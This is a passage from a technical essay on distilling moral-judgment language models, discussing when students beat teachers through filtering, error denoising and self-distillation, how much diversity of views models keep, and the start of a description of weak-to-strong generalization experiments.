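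The advantage can disappear when checking requires the same knowledge as answering. A model that hasn't learned when a treaty was signed will also struggle to judge a proposed date. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which Qwen-2 was no better at checking factual answers than at generating them, although the paper attributes this to facts the model had already learned well. It also cites evidence that self-improvement methods are fragile when the checker makes mistakes, and work on other tasks in which models were better at generating answers than at checking them.

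Listing moral considerations resembles the mathematical case in that finding everything that bears on an act requires a search, while checking whether one named consideration bears on it is a yes-or-no question. Verdicts are more like the factual case. A model that gives honesty too little weight when deciding whether to lie will probably make the same mistake when checking someone else's decision, because a verdict has no chain of steps to inspect separately.

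Even a perfect filter can only remove items, so it can't add a consideration missing from the 100 candidates. The gain in coverage has to come from the large pool. Kaleido's results fit this, since the version with no relevance filter still won 81.4% of comparisons on coverage.

### The teacher with the same candidates and filter

Neither study gave the teacher the help that the student's results depended on. West and colleagues left out GPT-3 combined with the critic because the critic might reject every answer for some inputs. That reason is weak. They had generated ten inferences per input for the training data, and the strictest critic kept 38% of statements. If rejections were independent, it would reject all ten for only about 0.8% of inputs. The real figure would be higher because some events are consistently hard for the model, but the researchers could have avoided empty answers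 by taking the candidate the critic scored highest.

GPT-3 with the critic would probably have beaten the student. Its filtered statements had an acceptance rate of 96.4%, compared with 87.5% for the best student. The test events were harder for GPT-3 than the events it had generated itself, but they lowered its unfiltered acceptance rate by only about 5 points.

Another of West and colleagues' experiments shows that a filter can hide large differences between generators, and that a weak model with a filter can easily beat a stronger one without it. They trained separate critics for several models. Without filtering, raters accepted 79.3% of Curie's statements and 64.7% of those from T5-11B, an open model. When the critics kept only the best 30%, the rates were 90.0% and 92.2%, which eliminated Curie's lead of nearly 15 points. T5-11B's small lead after filtering is too small to be meaningful,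 since each filtered rate rests on about 90 statements.

For Kaleido, the Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate of how much GPT-4 would have needed to gain from the same procedure to match the 3B full system. If GPT-4's overall strength is set to 0, the single-pass student's is −0.30 and the full system's is +0.22, so the procedure seems to have raised the student's strength by 0.52. GPT-4 would match the full system overall if it gained 42% as much. The corresponding figures are 56% for coverage and 47% for accuracy.

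GPT-4 might have gained less than that, because its first attempts left less to fix and part of the student's gain may come from its different training. But the experiment would have been cheap. At the dataset's average price per consideration, generating 100 candidates for each of the 200 test situations would have cost about $96. The ratings cost $3,168 for 11 systems, or $288 per system.

Recent work in other fields shows that a strong model can gain a lot from extra attempts. *Building and Evaluating Fixed-Voice Thai TTS from Synthetic Speech* (2026) measured how often a text-to-speech teacher pronounced difficult test items correctly. A single sample was correct for 72.8% of items. At least one sample was correct for 81.4% of items with six samples, and for 87.9% with 118. The two multi-sample figures are upper limits because they assume a judge that always picks out a correct sample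 when there is one.

They also show what extra attempts can't fix. If every item had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If the teacher's samples were independent and each had a probability p = 0.728 of being correct, at least one of n = 6 samples would be correct more than 99.9% of the time, far above the 81.4% observed. The teacher's errors were concentrated in particular items, which it got wrong repeatedly. GPT-4 may have similar gaps in the moral considerations it generates, and generating more candidates would do little to fill them.

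In *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026), students generally learned more when the researchers chose the teacher's answer from a larger pool. One student's scores on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition also depended heavily on the selection rule. The student averaged 40.0% per attempt, 43.1% when its most common answer counted, and 59.9% when only its best attempt counted.

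*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) gives a better example of how to compare teachers with students. It studies small models that add structured information to news articles. Graders used the same checklist to score the outputs of two teachers and their students, without knowing which model had produced each output. None of these three studies tests normative judgment, and the missing Kaleido comparison would need to use the same candidate pool, filter, and grading for teacher and student.

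"Equal effort" could also mean equal cost, which would favour the student. A 3-billion-parameter model can write and score 100 short candidates on a single GPU, while GPT-4 cost about 3.4 cents per list. Someone who needs millions of lists may reasonably care most about quality per dollar, but that doesn't show which model has better judgment.

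## How training removes a teacher's random errors

West and colleagues' student beat GPT-3 by about five points even without a critic, so filtering can't be the only reason a student outperforms its teacher. Training can also remove errors by itself. If a teacher's mistakes vary from one sample to the next, a student that learns from many samples may learn to give the teacher's most common answer, which can be right more often than a single sample.

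Suppose a teacher labels whether a consideration supports an act, opposes it or could do either, and each case has one right label. The probabilities in the table are invented. The teacher samples its labels at temperature 1, and the student always gives the teacher's most probable label (the mode).

| Cases | Share of cases | Right label | Likeliest wrong label | Teacher's score | Student's score |
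|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher usually right | 80% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% | 100% |
| Teacher usually wrong | 20% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 30% | 0% |
| All cases | 100% | | | 62% | 80% |

The student scores 18 points higher without any information that the teacher lacks. In the 80% of cases where the teacher is usually right, the student doesn't reproduce the teacher's random errors, which raises its score by 0.8 × 30 = 24 points. In the other 20%, the teacher's error is systematic, so the student learns it. The teacher still gets 30% of those labels right by chance and the student gets none, which lowers the student's relative score by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. If both kinds of case were equally common, the gain would be zero.

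The student's mistakes are also harder to spot. If someone asks the teacher five times about a case it usually gets wrong, the answers will conflict 92% of the time, which is a reason to check the case again. The student gives the same wrong label every time.

### Imitation, averaging and low temperature

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can outperform every source it learned from. They assume k sources, which could be people or models. Source i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y | x), and a randomly chosen source answers each training question. With unlimited data, a perfect imitator learns the average of the sources:

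$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Their Proposition 1 is that this model, sampled at temperature 1, never beats its best source. An expected score R is a weighted sum of answer probabilities, so the score of the average is the average of the scores:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

With a single teacher the two sides are equal, which gives the ceiling described earlier.

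Proposition 2 shows that if a model would beat its best source by always giving its most likely answer, it will also beat that source at every temperature below some threshold. This is because, as the temperature falls towards zero, the model's probabilities shift smoothly onto that answer, and its expected score smoothly approaches the score it would get by always giving it.

Whether the mode is good enough depends on the sources. Proposition 3 covers a single source that gives the best answer except when it picks at random. Even if it picks at random from ten possible answers 90% of the time, it gives the best answer with probability 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 and each other answer with probability 0.09, so the mode is always the best answer.

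In Proposition 4, each source is perfect in its own field and guesses at random elsewhere. With five sources, ten possible answers per question, and questions spread evenly over the fields, each source scores 28%. Averaged over the sources, the right answer has a probability of 0.28 on every question and each wrong answer has 0.08, so a model that always gives the most likely answer gets every question right.

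Both results depend on wrong guesses being spread evenly, because that guarantees the right answer is the most common answer. This assumption fails for the cases in the table where the teacher is usually wrong.

Averaging several sources can correct even their systematic errors, if those errors differ. Suppose two sources each give the right answer with probability 0.4 and a wrong answer with probability 0.6, and their wrong answers are different. Each source's most likely answer is wrong, but in their average the right answer has probability 0.4 and each wrong answer has 0.3, so the most likely answer is right. A student with one teacher, like Kaleido, can't correct systematic errors this way, because every sample comes from the same biased distribution.

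### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, using only games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received each game as a string of moves, with no board, rules or player ratings. To rate a model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. The model lost a game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

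At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outperformed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In positions from 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players, its low-temperature moves raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points over moves sampled at temperature 1, and by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder at a key moment. If different players blunder in different ways, each blunder is unlikely when their moves are averaged, and a low temperature avoids it.

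Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because its data had too little variety. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in the datasets that included stronger players, which left less random error to remove. The data fit this explanation, but there are only three datasets. It's also possible that a model this small, playing without a board, can't get far beyond 1500 whatever it trains on.

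A person's rating reflects one attempt at each move, while the model's low-temperature move is closer to a vote among many players. The experiment therefore compares a group with its individual members. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

### Independent errors, shared errors and missing knowledge

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways for a model to beat its sources:

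- **Skill denoising:** the sources make independent errors, which cancel out.
- **Skill selection:** different sources are reliable on different subjects, and the model learns each subject mainly from the sources that know it.
- **Skill generalization:** the model combines pieces of knowledge that no single source has together.

To test denoising, the researchers built a large set of facts about fictional entities, so that knowledge from pretraining could not help. Each simulated source had some facts right, and in the others an entity was replaced with a random one of the same type. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on text from all the sources. With 100 sources, each correct on only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%, as Proposition 1 implies.

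The most common answer among many sources can be right even when each source is wrong 80% of the time, because the wrong answers are scattered. If 100 such sources say where someone was born, about 20 name the right city, and the other 80 may be split among dozens of others.

Errors can scatter much less when a moral label has only three options. If a source is right 20% of the time and splits its errors evenly, each wrong label has a probability of 40%, and voting would lower the score to zero. Voting helps only if the right label has a probability above one third when the errors are evenly split, or above one half when they all fall on one wrong label.

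Skill selection can work even when sources share misconceptions, as long as they write more about what they know. Suppose two sources are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's, so each scores 50% on an even mix of questions. If each writes 80% of the text on its own field, a perfect imitator is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, even at temperature 1. Proposition 1 doesn't apply because it assumes every source is equally likely to answer each question.

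For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of gain requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\right] > 0$$

where r is a source's expected score on question x and g is its share of the text about x. The source with the better answer must also tend to be the one that writes more. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since it also holds when one source is better at everything, and then mixing in the other can only hurt. In the experiment, the model reached near-perfect accuracy although each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough sources and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

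Generalization was harder. The researchers asked questions that link two facts, such as the birthplace of a company's founder, when no source had both. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Writing out the step turns the task into skill selection, because some source has the fact needed for each step.

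A single teacher responded to every situation in Kaleido's training data, so the student could not pick out better-informed sources. If training removed errors, it most likely did so by denoising.

### Students that can't memorize the noise

The theorems on low temperature assume that the student learns the teacher's full distribution of answers to every question. ValuePrism contains only one answer from GPT-4 for each situation, so a student can't learn which answer GPT-4 would give most often in that situation. It can still average the answers across similar situations, such as the 62 about lying to a friend, if it is too constrained to memorize each one.

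Most theoretical work on this effect studies self-distillation, in which the teacher and student have the same architecture. In that work, the noise is in the labels the teacher trained on, whereas the errors discussed so far arise when a teacher samples its answers. In both cases, a constrained student reproduces the pattern shared by many examples more easily than the mistake in any one of them.

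Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, show what this costs. In their linear regression model, the constraint is a penalty that shrinks every coefficient towards zero. For a single coefficient with true value θ and noise e, the teacher's estimate is (θ + e)/(1 + c), where c is the strength of the penalty relative to the evidence in the data. A student that fits the teacher's predictions under the same penalty shrinks the estimate again, to (θ + e)/(1 + c)². With c = 1 and v for the variance of the noise, the expected squared errors are

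$$\text{teacher: } \tfrac{1}{4}\theta^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}v \qquad\qquad \text{student: } \tfrac{9}{16}\theta^2 + \tfrac{1}{16}v$$

The θ² term is the squared bias, which comes from shrinking the true value, and the v term is the variance, which comes from the noise. The student has more bias and less variance than the teacher, so it is better only if the data are noisy enough, which here means v must be greater than (5/3)θ².

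If there were only one coefficient, the teacher could get the same result from a penalty three times as large. When there are many, retraining shrinks the poorly supported ones most. Das and Sanghavi prove that the best student, which may also use the original labels, beats the best-tuned teacher in some cases but not others.

Their experiments on image classification show the same dependence on noise. Students trained only on the teacher's predictions did 0.04 to 0.37 points worse than the teacher when the labels were clean. When half the labels were randomly wrong, they gained 8.5 points on one dataset, 2.1 on another and 1.1 on a third.

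Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, describe the process as averaging labels over similar examples. Under simplifying assumptions, a model's output for a training example is

$$p^t \times \text{own label} + (q^t - p^t) \times \text{class average} + (1 - q^t) \times \text{uniform}$$

Here t = 1 is the teacher and t = 2 is its student. "Own label" is the example's label in the training data, which may be wrong, and "class average" is the average label of all examples that truly belong to the same class. The constants p and q depend on the penalty and on how similar the examples are, and p is smaller than q. Because p^t shrinks faster than q^t, the student relies less on the example's own label than the teacher does, and more on the class average.

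The model classifies every example correctly if, in each class, the share of right labels C_right exceeds the share of any single wrong label C_wrong by a sufficient margin:

$$C_{right} - C_{wrong} > \frac{1}{(q/p)^t - 1}$$

This mechanism can reproduce the numbers in the worked example if we treat the table's probabilities as shares of right and wrong labels in the training data and set q/p = 3. The required margin is then 0.5 for the teacher and 0.125 for the student. In classes with 70% right labels and 30% wrong, the margin is 0.4, so the teacher repeats the wrong labels and scores 70%, while the student corrects them all. In classes where 30% of labels are right and 60% share one wrong label, the teacher scores 30%. The student relies so much on the class average that it also gets the correctly labelled examples wrong and scores 0%.

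Real gains are much smaller than the theorem's jump to 100%. Jeong and Chung corrupted 85% of the labels in a 100-class image dataset, spreading the errors evenly so that the right label was still the most common within each class. One round of self-distillation raised accuracy from 35.3% to 38.3%. Further rounds helped only a little, and in theory too many rounds make all outputs uniform.

The theory also assumes that examples with the same true label resemble each other more than they resemble examples with different labels. Moral cases don't always fit this assumption. Taking bread from a supermarket to feed a hungry child looks much like taking it from another hungry child, but the two should be labeled differently. A student that averages over the hundreds of entries about stealing bread in ValuePrism could treat an important exception as noise.

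Language models trained on a teacher's text receive only its chosen answers, not its probabilities. This may not matter much for removing errors. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, calculated how much a simple classifier gains from each kind of label. Most of the gain came from removing noise, and plain labels did this about as well as probabilities. When there was no noise to remove, learning from probabilities improved accuracy by less than 0.4 points.

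*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) studies a situation closer to Kaleido's, in which the student trains only on a fixed teacher's answers to new inputs. The student can beat the teacher but isn't guaranteed to. In the paper's image experiment with 20% of labels corrupted, the student scored 57.3% at one moderate penalty, compared with the teacher's 54.0%. At the strongest penalty, the teacher scored 35.9% and the student 2.3%. The best of the nine teachers scored 57.7%, slightly more than the best student, so tuning the teacher would have worked as well as training a student.

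They also prove a version of the fall in accuracy from 30% to 0%. In their simplified model with two labels, if the teacher is wrong on more than half the cases, the student is wrong on every case, including those the teacher got right.

Dang and colleagues show that in linear regression, a weighted combination of the teacher's and student's predictions almost always beats the teacher if one knows the right weight. Finding that weight requires a sample of true labels, because the training data look the same whether the truth is the teacher's prediction plus random noise, in which case it is best to ignore the student, or the student's prediction plus random noise, in which case it is best to ignore the teacher. When a student disagrees with its teacher about a moral question, we likewise can't tell from their answers alone whether the student has corrected an error or made one.

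### Getting the same gain without a student

In the worked example, the student leads only because the comparison uses a single random sample from the teacher. The teacher could also score 80% by always giving its most probable label. A user who can't see the probabilities can approach that score by asking several times and taking the most common label. A vote over five samples would score about 71%, and a vote over 25 just under 80%.

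The mode is harder to find when answers are longer than a word or two. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature at each token is different from sharpening the probabilities of complete answers. In the earlier toy model of lying to a friend, halving the temperature lowered the probability of "Honesty" from 40% to 38%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers and rescaling them would have raised it to 62%.

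How much this matters varies by task. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that sharpening complete answers raised one model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 63.1%, with an ordinary low temperature, to 70.6%. The advantage disappeared on difficult science questions. Sharpening helped only when the model's distribution already somewhat favoured good answers.

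There is evidence from programming that training can improve a model more than changing its temperature can. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on its own solutions to about 10,000 problems, using one solution per problem without checking whether it worked. Its success rate on a separate set of problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Changing the original model's temperature only moved its score between 41.3% and 43.5%.

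Zhang, Bai and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing places in code where only one token is right from places where several approaches are reasonable. A low temperature prevents mistakes in the first but removes useful variety in the second, and a single setting has to serve both. They excluded improbable tokens when sampling the training solutions, so the model could learn to avoid bad tokens where only one is right and still keep several approaches elsewhere. They compared this with changing the temperature, which is different from taking a majority vote. Voting on programs is difficult because two correct programs rarely match word for word.

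Labelling moral considerations is more like the worked example than like programming, because the answer is a single word. If GPT-4's labels had contained many random errors, a student that gave its most probable label should have been more accurate than GPT-4. Kaleido's 11B model only matched GPT-4, so either GPT-4's labels contained few random errors or the student added about as many errors as it removed.

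## Averaging over many acceptable answers

When GPT-4 labels a consideration as supporting or opposing an act, usually only one label is right. But dozens of considerations may be right when it lists them, so a list of seven has to leave most of them out. If the omissions vary from list to list, a student that trains on many lists can learn more considerations than any single list contains. This resembles removing random errors, except that the student can gain by keeping the less common answers.

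### Pooling lists from similar situations

ValuePrism has only one GPT-4 list of considerations per situation, but many situations are nearly identical. Sorensen and colleagues used 80% of all situations for training, so the student, Kaleido, probably saw about 586 of the 732 variants of stealing bread. Kaleido is trained to generate one consideration at a time, so the loss for a single list of seven is lowest when it gives each item a probability of one in seven. If it treats similar situations alike, its probabilities will instead approach each consideration's frequency in their combined lists.

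Suppose GPT-4 includes a given consideration in each list with probability p, independently of its other lists. The chance that the consideration appears at least once in n lists is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of lists that include it | In 10 lists | In 50 lists | In 586 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 44% |
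| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ten lists almost certainly include a consideration that GPT-4 lists 47% of the time, and probably miss one that it lists 2% of the time. Hundreds of lists would include both, but only the bread cluster is large enough to provide that many. The second largest cluster, about giving to charity, has only 81 situations, and the one about lying to a friend has 62, of which about 50 are for training.

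A consideration can be in the training data and still be missing from the student's list. Suppose that for some kind of situation, GPT-4 includes each of 4 considerations in 90% of its lists, each of 6 others in 47%, and each of 30 rare ones in 2%. Its average list then has 4 × 0.90 + 6 × 0.47 + 30 × 0.02, or about 7 items.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two measures for judging such lists. If M is the set of items the model gives and H is the set that people support, then

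$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|} \qquad\qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

The table applies them to one GPT-4 list, to ten lists merged, and to a student that has learned the frequencies and names the eight most common considerations. The 30 rare considerations count as mistakes in the two middle columns and as sound in the last column. If they are sound, every list has a validity of 100%.

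| List | Items | Coverage, rare items mistaken | Validity, rare items mistaken | Coverage, rare items sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 list | 7.0 | 64% | 91% | 18% |
| Ten GPT-4 lists merged | 15.5 | 99.9% | 65% | 39% |
| Student's eight most common | 8.0 | 80% | 100% | 20% |

If the rare considerations are mistakes, the student's list is clearly better than GPT-4's. If they are sound, the student leads by about two points, but only because its list has one extra item. The student's list also includes none of the 30 rare considerations, while 45% of GPT-4's lists include at least one. The merged list has the best coverage either way, because adding items cannot lower coverage.

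This may help explain why Kaleido's single-pass student did worse than GPT-4 on coverage while the full system did better. The single-pass student's lists averaged only 6.8 items, which left little room for what it had pooled.

GPT-4 could also have pooled several of its own lists, but asking it again about the same situation doesn't add considerations from similar situations. If GPT-4 often mentions the baker's livelihood when someone steals bread but never does in one particular case, a student may add it there. The addition corrects an oversight if the baker loses money, but is a mistake if the shop had thrown the bread away.

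### Covering every peak or choosing one

How much of the teacher's variety a student keeps also depends on its training objective. With P for the teacher's probabilities and Q for the student's, the KL divergence can run in either direction:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_y Q(y)\,\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

Standard distillation minimizes the forward KL divergence, which is large when the student almost never gives an answer that the teacher often gives. The reverse KL divergence is large when the student often gives an answer that the teacher almost never gives. The choice between them matters only when the student can't match the teacher exactly.

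Suppose a teacher model's answers are split on whether it is wrong to report a friend for tax fraud, and a limited student model can learn only one of two patterns. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Answer | Teacher | Spread-out student | One-sided student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly wrong | 45% | 20% | 90% |
| Somewhat wrong | 4% | 20% | 7% |
| Neither | 2% | 20% | 1% |
| Somewhat acceptable | 4% | 20% | 1% |
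| Clearly acceptable | 45% | 20% | 1% |
| Forward KL | | **0.56** | 1.45 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.78 | **0.60** |

Minimising forward KL selects the spread-out student, which covers both peaks but gives a middling answer 60% of the time, versus 10% for the teacher. The one-sided student has the lower reverse KL. It nearly always gives an answer the teacher often gives, but almost never expresses the opposite view. With only five short answers, a real language model could easily learn both peaks. The problem is worse for long answers, which can vary in far more ways than a small model can match.

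*Beyond Single Tokens* (Hoogeboom, Ruhe and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to explain why its students outperform their teachers. Both are discrete diffusion models, which start from masked or random tokens and fill in many at each step. The teachers train by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimizing forward KL. The students learn from their own samples to produce good output in fewer steps, which the paper likens to minimizing reverse KL. It suggests that this may shift probability towards the most likely outputs while leaving some on the rest.

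FID measures the distance between generated and real images. On small images, one teacher had an FID of 6.4 after 1,024 steps, and its student had an FID of 3.5 after 64. On text, the distance from real writing was 0.275 for a teacher using 256 steps and 0.225 for a student using 32. The student's text was only slightly less varied than the teacher's, with an entropy of 5.05 compared with 5.13. Real text had an entropy of 5.44.

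The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. The text teacher already used nucleus sampling at the setting that gave it the best score, so excluding more improbable tokens would not have closed the gap. The students may also have fixed a flaw in the teachers, which choose the tokens within each step independently, so the tokens can be inconsistent with each other. A student learns to coordinate them. In theory, training ends with the student matching the teacher's distribution exactly, and Hoogeboom and colleagues expect a student's lead to disappear if the student takes enough steps.

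### Conflicts that a verdict hides

A single verdict usually can't include both sides of a moral conflict, as a list can. If a teacher calls an act acceptable in 55% of its answers and wrong in 45%, a student that always gives the most common answer will call it acceptable every time. This would remove errors on a factual question, but on a moral question it may remove a reasonable view. Sorensen and colleagues built Kaleido partly because of this problem, arguing that AI systems "fit to averages by default" and so erase conflicts between values.

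Kaleido's own verdicts have the same weakness. In the weighted sum described earlier, a total near zero can mean either that strong considerations cancel out or that hardly anything bears on the act. Entropy can tell these apart. If p_k is the share of the total weight behind label k, such as "supports" or "opposes", the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Kaleido's published list for rising against an evil government has five considerations in favour and four against. If they all count equally, their sum is +1 and their entropy is 0.69, almost the maximum for two labels. An act with a single consideration in its favour also has a sum of +1, but its entropy is zero. The entropy is also zero for stealing candy from a baby, because all seven considerations oppose it.

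Sorensen and colleagues tested whether high entropy in Kaleido's verdicts identifies contested cases. They used *MoralChoice*, which has 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, and moral judgments from *SocialChem* that crowdworkers thought either at least 99% or fewer than half of people would share. In both datasets, cases with higher entropy were more likely to be ambiguous or controversial, although Kaleido was not trained to predict ambiguity or controversy.

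These tests were fairly easy because they left out the cases in between and the researchers chose the cut-off that best separated the two groups. Entropy also can't reveal a conflict if GPT-4 consistently leaves one side's considerations off the list, so a contested case will look settled.

### Training only on the top-ranked answers

Training a student on only the best answers can also narrow its range of answers. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained students to write contexts that make an act more or less acceptable. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less acceptable "to get revenge". In each of two rounds, a student wrote ten contexts that made each act more acceptable and ten that made it less acceptable. Filters removed invalid and repetitive contexts, and the next student trained on the rest. In a variant, the next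 student trained only on top-ranked contexts.

The table shows how many of ten sampled contexts human raters found valid, and how many of those were distinct. Two contexts counted as the same if a language model judged that each implied the other.

| Round | Training data | Valid | Valid and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | All contexts that passed the filters | 6.04 | 5.05 |
| One | Top-ranked only | 5.74 | 2.54 |
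| Two | All contexts that passed the filters | 6.26 | 5.21 |
| Two | Top-ranked only | 6.13 | 2.16 |

Training on top-ranked contexts hardly changed the number of valid answers, but it cut the number of distinct ones by about half or more. A test of one answer per question would not have shown this drop. When each student gave only its most likely context, raters accepted 59% of the top-ranked variant's contexts and 60% of the standard student's in round one, and 62% of each in round two.

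The top-ranked datasets were also about eight times smaller, which could have reduced variety but is unlikely to be the main cause. The first student in the project trained on only 85,000 of GPT-3's contexts, compared with 53,000 and 57,000 for the two top-ranked variants, yet on average 4.78 of its 5.36 valid contexts were distinct. GPT-3 had written two contexts per act in each direction, so this student's training data often included more than one good answer to the same question.

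### How wide a range of views models express

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* outlines three ways for a model to reflect a range of views. A model with Overton pluralism includes every reasonable answer in one response, one with steerable pluralism reflects a particular perspective when asked, and one with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as people in some population do. A model can lose distributional pluralism while gaining Overton pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that models give less varied answers after alignment training largely because they drop unhelpful content and write longer responses that each combine material from several of the original model's answers.

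Models still leave out many views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 people in the US about 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own opinions, voted on one another's, and rated how well responses from eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, represented their views. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a response as covering a group's viewpoint if the group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average. They found six viewpoints on gun control, so a response covering two would score 2/6, or 0.33, even if about two-thirds of participants held those two.

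The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average. GPT-5.4's score of 0.441, mentioned earlier, comes from an adjusted version of this benchmark. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the original eight models covered it raised the score to 0.687. If each model independently had a 39% chance of covering each viewpoint, the eight together would have covered about 98%. The models therefore tend to miss the same viewpoints, and pooling their answers would still leave many uncovered. Even 0.687 may be too high, because people who felt represented by one model's response might not feel represented by a longer one that combined all eight.

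In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found signs of the same narrowness in open-ended writing. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 prompts and measured how similar the responses' embeddings were. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt pairs. Responses from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows that these figures exaggerate the problem. Responses to the same prompt typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

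Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 newer models write 750 metaphors about time. About 80% of the responses compared time to a river, 14% to a weaver and 2% to a candle, and some offered several metaphors. Ten responses drawn at random would almost certainly include a river but have only about a 20% chance of including a candle, much like the common and rare considerations in GPT-4's lists. Asking for less predictable metaphors made the most common idea less dominant but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas.

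Training can widen the range of outputs further. *Spectrum Tuning* shows a model a task description followed by many outputs from the same source, such as one person's survey answers or a set of poems, in random order. It trains the model to predict each output, using the same kind of loss as standard distillation. Because the description fits many outputs, the model minimizes its loss by spreading its probability over all of them. The method uses each example only once, which limits memorization.

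The researchers then asked models for 100 answers to each of 22 tasks with many valid answers. The table gives the average number of distinct valid answers.

| Model family | Standard instruction tuning | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.2 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | about 5 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.0 | 37.4 |

With this gain, somewhat fewer of the answers were valid. Spectrum Tuning also brought Gemma's answers to survey questions from around the world much closer to the spread of human opinion, reducing a measure of the mismatch from 0.270 to 0.077. The original pretrained model scored 0.094, so most of this improvement reversed the effect of instruction tuning.

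The range of views in a model's response also depends on what information the prompt gives about the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's free-form answers into separate claims and checks how many a model's response covers. Coverage falls when the prompt reveals the user's belief.

Rewarding coverage directly can lead a model to pad its answers. When Fu and colleagues stopped rewarding a small model for making each perspective distinct, its responses kept getting longer during training, and the share of distinct perspectives fell from about 98% to about 90%, while coverage stayed nearly the same. Giving distinctness more weight than in their final setting made the perspectives only slightly more distinct and lowered the coverage score on one set of questions from 54.6 to 48.8.

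## What the student brings from its own pretraining

The student in a distillation experiment has usually already been pretrained. Kaleido started from Flan-T5, which had already learned to associate lying with honesty and friendship from pretraining on web text. If GPT-4 mislabelled honesty as supporting a lie, the label would conflict with those associations, while a correct label would fit them. The student might therefore learn correct labels more readily than mistaken ones, even if the teacher makes the same mistake repeatedly.

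We can roughly treat pretraining as a set of earlier labels. Suppose it is worth ten labels about honesty and lying, nine of them right, and the teacher adds five more, three of them wrong. A student with no pretraining would learn the wrong answer from the teacher's five labels. The pretrained student has 11 right labels out of 15, so it keeps the right answer. But if the teacher supplies 500 labels with the same error rate, only 209 of the 510 are right, and the student adopts the mistake. Removing random errors wouldn't help in either case, because the teacher's most common label is wrong.

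### Weak supervisors and strong students

The best-known experiments on this effect come from OpenAI and reverse the usual arrangement. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had small models teach much larger ones. They wanted to know whether people could supervise future models more capable than themselves, and the small model stood in for the people. The design has three steps:

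1. A small model, the weak supervisor, trains on half of a dataset with correct labels.
2. The supervisor labels the other half, and a large pretrained model, the student, trains on those labels.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, which shows the best result one could expect from it.

The researchers report the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the supervisor and this ceiling that the student covers:

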